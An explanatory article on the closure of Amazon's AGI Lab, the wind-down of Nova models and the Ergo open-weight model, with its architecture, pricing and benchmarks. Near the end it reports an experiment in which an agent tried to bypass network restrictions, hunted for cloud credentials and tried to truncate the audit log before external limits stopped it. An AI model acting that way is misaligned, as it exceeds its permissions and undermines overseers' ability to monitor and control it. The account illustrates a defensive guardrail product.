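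The memo praised Prasad for twelve foundation models that tens of thousands of companies were using. It said leaving was his decision but gave no reason. Nusca and Goldman found the news somewhat surprising because Prasad had just been discussing the latest Nova models at Amazon's annual cloud conference, re:Invent. They also noted two years of press coverage suggesting that Amazon's work on Alexa and AGI had fallen behind competitors'.

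Jassy did not mention Luan or the AGI Lab, and wrote that DeSantis would soon share the rest of the new structure. Prasad, who had brought Luan into Amazon to work under him, was about to leave.

### Luan leaves, February 2026

In January 2026 Amazon cut 16,000 jobs across the company. Luan left in February, according to GeekWire, about 20 months after arriving from Adept. GeekWire did not report why he left or what he did next. Elsen, Odena and Nye had already left, so Amazon had lost at least four of the five Adept founders it hired in 2024.

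The December memo shows that Amazon reorganized about two months before Luan left. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* puts DeSantis's takeover after Luan's exit, which wrongly suggests that Amazon reorganized to fill the gap left by two executives. Luan may have left because Jassy had just redesigned the structure around the base model and the chips. He may also have left because his retention bonus had been paid out by then, but Amazon has not published its terms. The timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

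The lab carried on without him for about five months and was still publishing its work in late May.

### Layoffs and closure, July 2026

On July 22, after Reuters reported the cuts, Amazon confirmed that it had laid off people in the AGI organization but did not say how many. In a statement to Millward, a spokesperson called large AI models "one of the most important things we're working on" and said the company was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers". Laid-off US employees would get 90 days of pay and benefits and help finding a new job, and would be eligible for severance.

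Later that week, Amazon confirmed to GeekWire that it was also closing the AGI organization's San Francisco site. The Information had reported the closure first. The lab had existed for just over 19 months.

The Information reported that the lab had about 80 people at its peak, roughly the size Luan and Abbeel had planned. More than a dozen of the roughly 50 people hired from Adept, or at least a quarter, had since left. "More than a dozen" suggests fewer than two dozen, so more than half of the Adept hires were probably still at Amazon.

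The Next Web wrote that the people who built the lab were "being let go". This may be too broad, because Amazon said that affected employees could look for other roles in the company. Neither Amazon nor the news reports gave the number of employees who moved to other teams.

Two parts of the work survived. AWS kept Nova Act running for its customers, and Abbeel's team continued to build the base model.

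### Fewer Nova models

On July 28, less than a week after Amazon confirmed the layoffs, Business Insider reported that the company was winding down most of its flagship Nova models. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to a summary by Asharq Al-Awsat, *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026). The models being wound down included the high-end Premier and Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas.

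Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, adds that some employees called the new status "KTLO", for "keep the lights on". Amazon would support the models for existing customers but no longer prioritize developing them. Resources would go to Frontier Model Research, which was preparing a new flagship model for re:Invent.

Omni was less than eight months old. Amazon had announced it in December 2025 as a reasoning model that could process text, images, video and speech, according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025). The launch came about two weeks before the reorganization, so Prasad's team had presumably already done most of the work on it. Jassy's memo still presented the Nova 2 family as a success.

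The four models named do not include Nova 2 Lite, the basis of the commercial version of Nova Act, or the Nova speech model. Their omission is only weak evidence that Amazon planned to keep developing them, because Business Insider's sources said that "most" of the flagship models were affected, and the list of four may be incomplete. Amazon later confirmed one of the sources' claims by releasing a new model from Abbeel's team at re:Invent.

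The lab closed the week before Constantin described its closure as a story from "months ago". The layoffs, the site closure and the first report of the Nova wind-down all came within seven days, so they were probably part of the same plan.

Such a plan could free up computing power. A video generator and a large reasoning model each need their own training runs and experiments, and chips used for one are not available for the other or for paying cloud customers. Amazon had plenty of money for chips, and forecast $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, but it still had to decide which projects got them first. It now seemed to be concentrating on a few big projects, as Luan thought OpenAI had done, and his former lab was not among them.

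### Ergo

DeSantis presented the new model, Ergo, at re:Invent on December 1, 2026. It was the first open-weight model Amazon had developed itself, so anyone can download its trained parameters. Amazon's Frontier Model Research team wrote the announcement. Amazon (2026) describes Ergo as "an agentic reasoning model built for real-world work", particularly software development and business tasks with many steps.

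Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, said that Ergo was the first model from a new "production line" that Amazon had begun building about 11 months earlier (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). That puts the start around January 2026, just after Abbeel took over. Amazon had been working on the line for about six months when it closed the lab.

#### Design

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them, or 5%, for each token. This is possible because it is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many smaller networks and uses a few at a time. According to TrustList's directory entry *Ergo*, the model uses eight of 256 experts for each token, plus a separate one that it always uses.

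In the usual form of this design, each such layer works as follows:

1. A small network called a router gives every expert a score for the current token.
2. The layer runs only the eight experts with the highest scores, along with the shared expert.
3. It adds up the results. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, the output is *E*₀(*x*) + Σ *gᵢEᵢ*(*x*), where *E*₀ is the shared expert, the sum covers the eight chosen experts, and *gᵢ* is the weight that the router gives to expert *i*.

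The model can store what it has learned in all 1.1 trillion parameters while doing about as much calculation per token as a model with 55 billion. But all the parameters still have to fit in memory, because the next token may go to different experts. According to TrustList, the most compact version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves little for anything else. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) points out that companies will find a model of this size difficult to run on their own premises.

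Amazon's download page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 598 billion parameters, not 1.1 trillion. The two figures are probably compatible, because the compact version stores most parameters as 4-bit numbers and can pack two into each 8-bit byte. Counting each packed byte as one parameter would give about half the true number, plus some extra values needed to decode the parameters.

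Ergo can process about a million tokens of input at once and generate up to 128,000. Its input and output are limited to text, so it cannot process screenshots.

#### Price and speed

Amazon charges $1 per million tokens that Ergo reads and $3 per million that it writes. *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026) reports that text the system has already processed and stored costs only $0.03 per million tokens. This discount matters for agents because they typically reread a task's history at every step. An agent that took 50 steps and reread an average of 100,000 tokens at each would reread 5 million tokens, which would cost $5 at the full price but $0.15 if they were all in storage.

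Ergo generates more than 400 tokens per second on Trainium3, one of Amazon's own chips. Amazon says this is more than twice the speed of comparable models. A faster version, Ergo Turbo, generates up to 2,200 tokens per second and is in limited preview. A 20,000-token answer would take about 50 seconds with the standard version and 9 seconds with Turbo.

Turbo divides the work between two chips. Trainium3 processes the prompt, which mostly requires a lot of calculation at once. A new chip then generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the hardware has to fetch the active parameters from memory, so memory speed is often the limit. If each parameter takes half a byte, 55 billion active parameters take up 27.5 gigabytes. Generating 2,200 tokens per second for a single user, one after another, would mean fetching about 60 terabytes every second. The new chip has a large amount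 of very fast built-in memory to reduce the time spent fetching parameters.

Jassy had given this kind of joint work on models and chips as a reason for the reorganization. Fried notes that Amazon can offer Ergo as a free download and still earn revenue from customers who run it on AWS.

#### Test results

Amazon compared Ergo with other open-weight models and with the leading closed ones. The table shows eight of the twelve tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, is the strongest open-weight competitor. The closed models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI.

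| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
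| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public, science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA (public, professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (public, professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 87.5 |

Ergo's best results are close to those of the leading models. It beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE and on AutomationBench-AA, whose scores come from an independent leaderboard. It is much further behind on the longest tasks, where it scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6, probably in part because small error rates compound over a long task.

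Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's internal tests but lost to it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon considers its internal tests the most objective because it kept their data out of training, whereas a model may have seen material related to a public test. But the internal tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so a team that works there has a good idea of what they look like even if it never trains on them. Both factors may partly explain the difference in results. The public results are the better guide for a customer whose work does not resemble Amazon's.

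Amazon also emphasized that Ergo ranked first among US open-weight models on all seven coding tests it reported. The published scores support this, but Ergo did not lead in every kind of work. It came sixth of the eight open-weight models on GDPval-AA, although most of those scores were close together.

On AI SWE, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. Ergo also succeeded more often, which widens its cost advantage. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $2.16 per completed task for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi, a difference of 20%. That figure comes from one of Amazon's own tests and could differ elsewhere.

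#### How far behind Ergo is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different periods on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

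Ergo scored 323 on this index. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Ergo's release, and the lag had grown to 177 days by December 3. The best public model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which put it 93 days behind. Other major open-weight models lagged by roughly two to six months at release, so Ergo's lag was at the long end of the normal range.

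A closed model had therefore reached Ergo's level in early June, about six weeks before Amazon shut the AGI Lab. The lag doesn't show how long Amazon would need to catch up, because the leading companies are improving too, and Raschka notes that they may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

### The lab and Ergo

Amazon credits Ergo to Frontier Model Research, and no known public account links the model to the AGI Lab's people or methods. Some connection is plausible, since Abbeel was supposed to work closely with Luan from the start and, according to Luan, the lab had contributed technology to Nova. Some of the lab's employees may also have moved to Abbeel's team before or after the closure.

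The lab's method of training agents with automatic checks could transfer too, because a program can run tests on the code a software agent writes. But companies across the industry train coding agents this way, so if Abbeel's team did the same, that would not show it got the idea from the lab.

The lab's most distinctive work probably did not go directly into Ergo, because Nova Act works from screenshots and Ergo takes only text. Ergo could still operate software through written commands, or work from a text description of a web page, roughly as Adept's ACT-1 did in 2022.

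### Explanations for the closure

Amazon said it was making cuts across the AGI organization to focus on what matters most to customers. It did not give this explanation specifically for the lab or name the initiatives it had in mind. Some of its actions are consistent with the explanation. GeekWire mentions a $1 billion program in which AWS engineers work inside customers' businesses to help them build agents. Amazon also said it released Ergo's weights because customers wanted to adapt the model or run it on their own hardware.

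However, the AGI Lab was already serving customers through Nova Act. If Amazon had only wanted to be more useful to customers, it might have kept that team and cut research that had no product. Its statement makes more sense as a judgment that a cheap general model for coding and office work would matter to more customers than a specialized browser agent. Amazon did not publish Nova Act's revenue or number of users, so outsiders can't check that judgment.

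The Next Web was harsher, writing that Amazon had "quit a race it never led". It argued that Amazon's real strategy was to sell infrastructure and agents while Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested heavily, built the best models.

The claim that Amazon "quit a race it never led" is more accurate about never leading than about quitting. Amazon released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model, four months after the closure, and Wood told Fried that the company had "high ambition" for later models. It also appears that Amazon had started this work before The Next Web's article, so Ergo was not a change of mind. But Amazon was still about six months behind the best public model. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

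Business Insider's sources said Amazon had stopped actively developing video, image and high-end multimodal models. The model it released instead handles only text. Jason Anderson, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Herrera that Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency, and "had to take a step backwards to take more steps forwards".

The lab's closure was weak evidence about the frontier AI race because the lab was never responsible for Amazon's base model. The Next Web described the lab both as a team chasing "human-level AI" and as one whose job was to make agents more useful to businesses. The second description is much closer to what Luan and Abbeel had announced.

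Another possible explanation is that the lab had lost too many people. Most of its founders had left, including the head of the lab, and so had the executive who hired them. Luan had argued that very few people could be trusted with a giant amount of computing power, so by his reasoning losing senior researchers would have done serious damage. A lab without its founding head also has nobody of the same standing to argue for its budget.

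But the departures can't fully explain the closure. Most of the Adept hires had probably stayed, and many of the lab's staff, who numbered about 80 at its peak, had never worked at Adept. The team was still publishing in May. The departures probably made the lab easier to close, but Amazon could have appointed a new head and hired replacements. Its decision not to do so suggests that its priorities had already changed.

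A fourth explanation is that AWS took over the work on agents. This is true of the product, since Nova Act was already an AWS service. AWS also had a growing set of other agent products, including AgentCore for running agents and Kiro for writing software, and it added several more at re:Invent 2026. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) describes Greenlight, a service that turns a company's written rules into fixed limits on what its agents can do. For example, a limit might prevent an agent from transferring more than a certain sum without a person's approval, regardless of the model's output.

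At the conference, Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, described an experiment that shows why such limits are useful. According to 金, researchers asked an agent to build a program that needed a file it could not download. The agent tried to get around the network restrictions, searched for cloud credentials and tried to cut short the audit log. Limits the researchers had set outside the model blocked each attempt, and the agent finally stopped and reported the problem.

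The AGI Lab had mainly tried to improve reliability by training the model to make fewer mistakes and to recover from those it made. Greenlight can stop an agent from sending money to the wrong account, but it can't train the agent to use a badly designed calendar on a travel site, so a business would want both approaches. AWS took over the lab's service and expanded its own work on agents, but there is little evidence that it took over the lab's research or hired many of its researchers.

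The sequence of events suggests that Amazon closed the lab to concentrate on one base model, although no Amazon executive has publicly given this reason. Jassy put models and chips under one executive in December 2025, and work on the new production line began within weeks. By the end of July 2026, Amazon had closed the separate agent lab and, according to Business Insider's sources, stopped developing most of the older models. The new model was built for agents. Once Amazon trained its main model to carry out long tasks, it had less reason to pay for a separate team that adapted a smaller model to do so.

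This explanation is incomplete because Ergo can't replace Nova Act. Many of the jobs the lab's customers automated, such as testing websites or filling in forms made for people, require seeing the page, which Ergo can't do. Amazon may plan to add image input to a later model, or it may have decided that the market for browser agents was too small to justify a separate lab.
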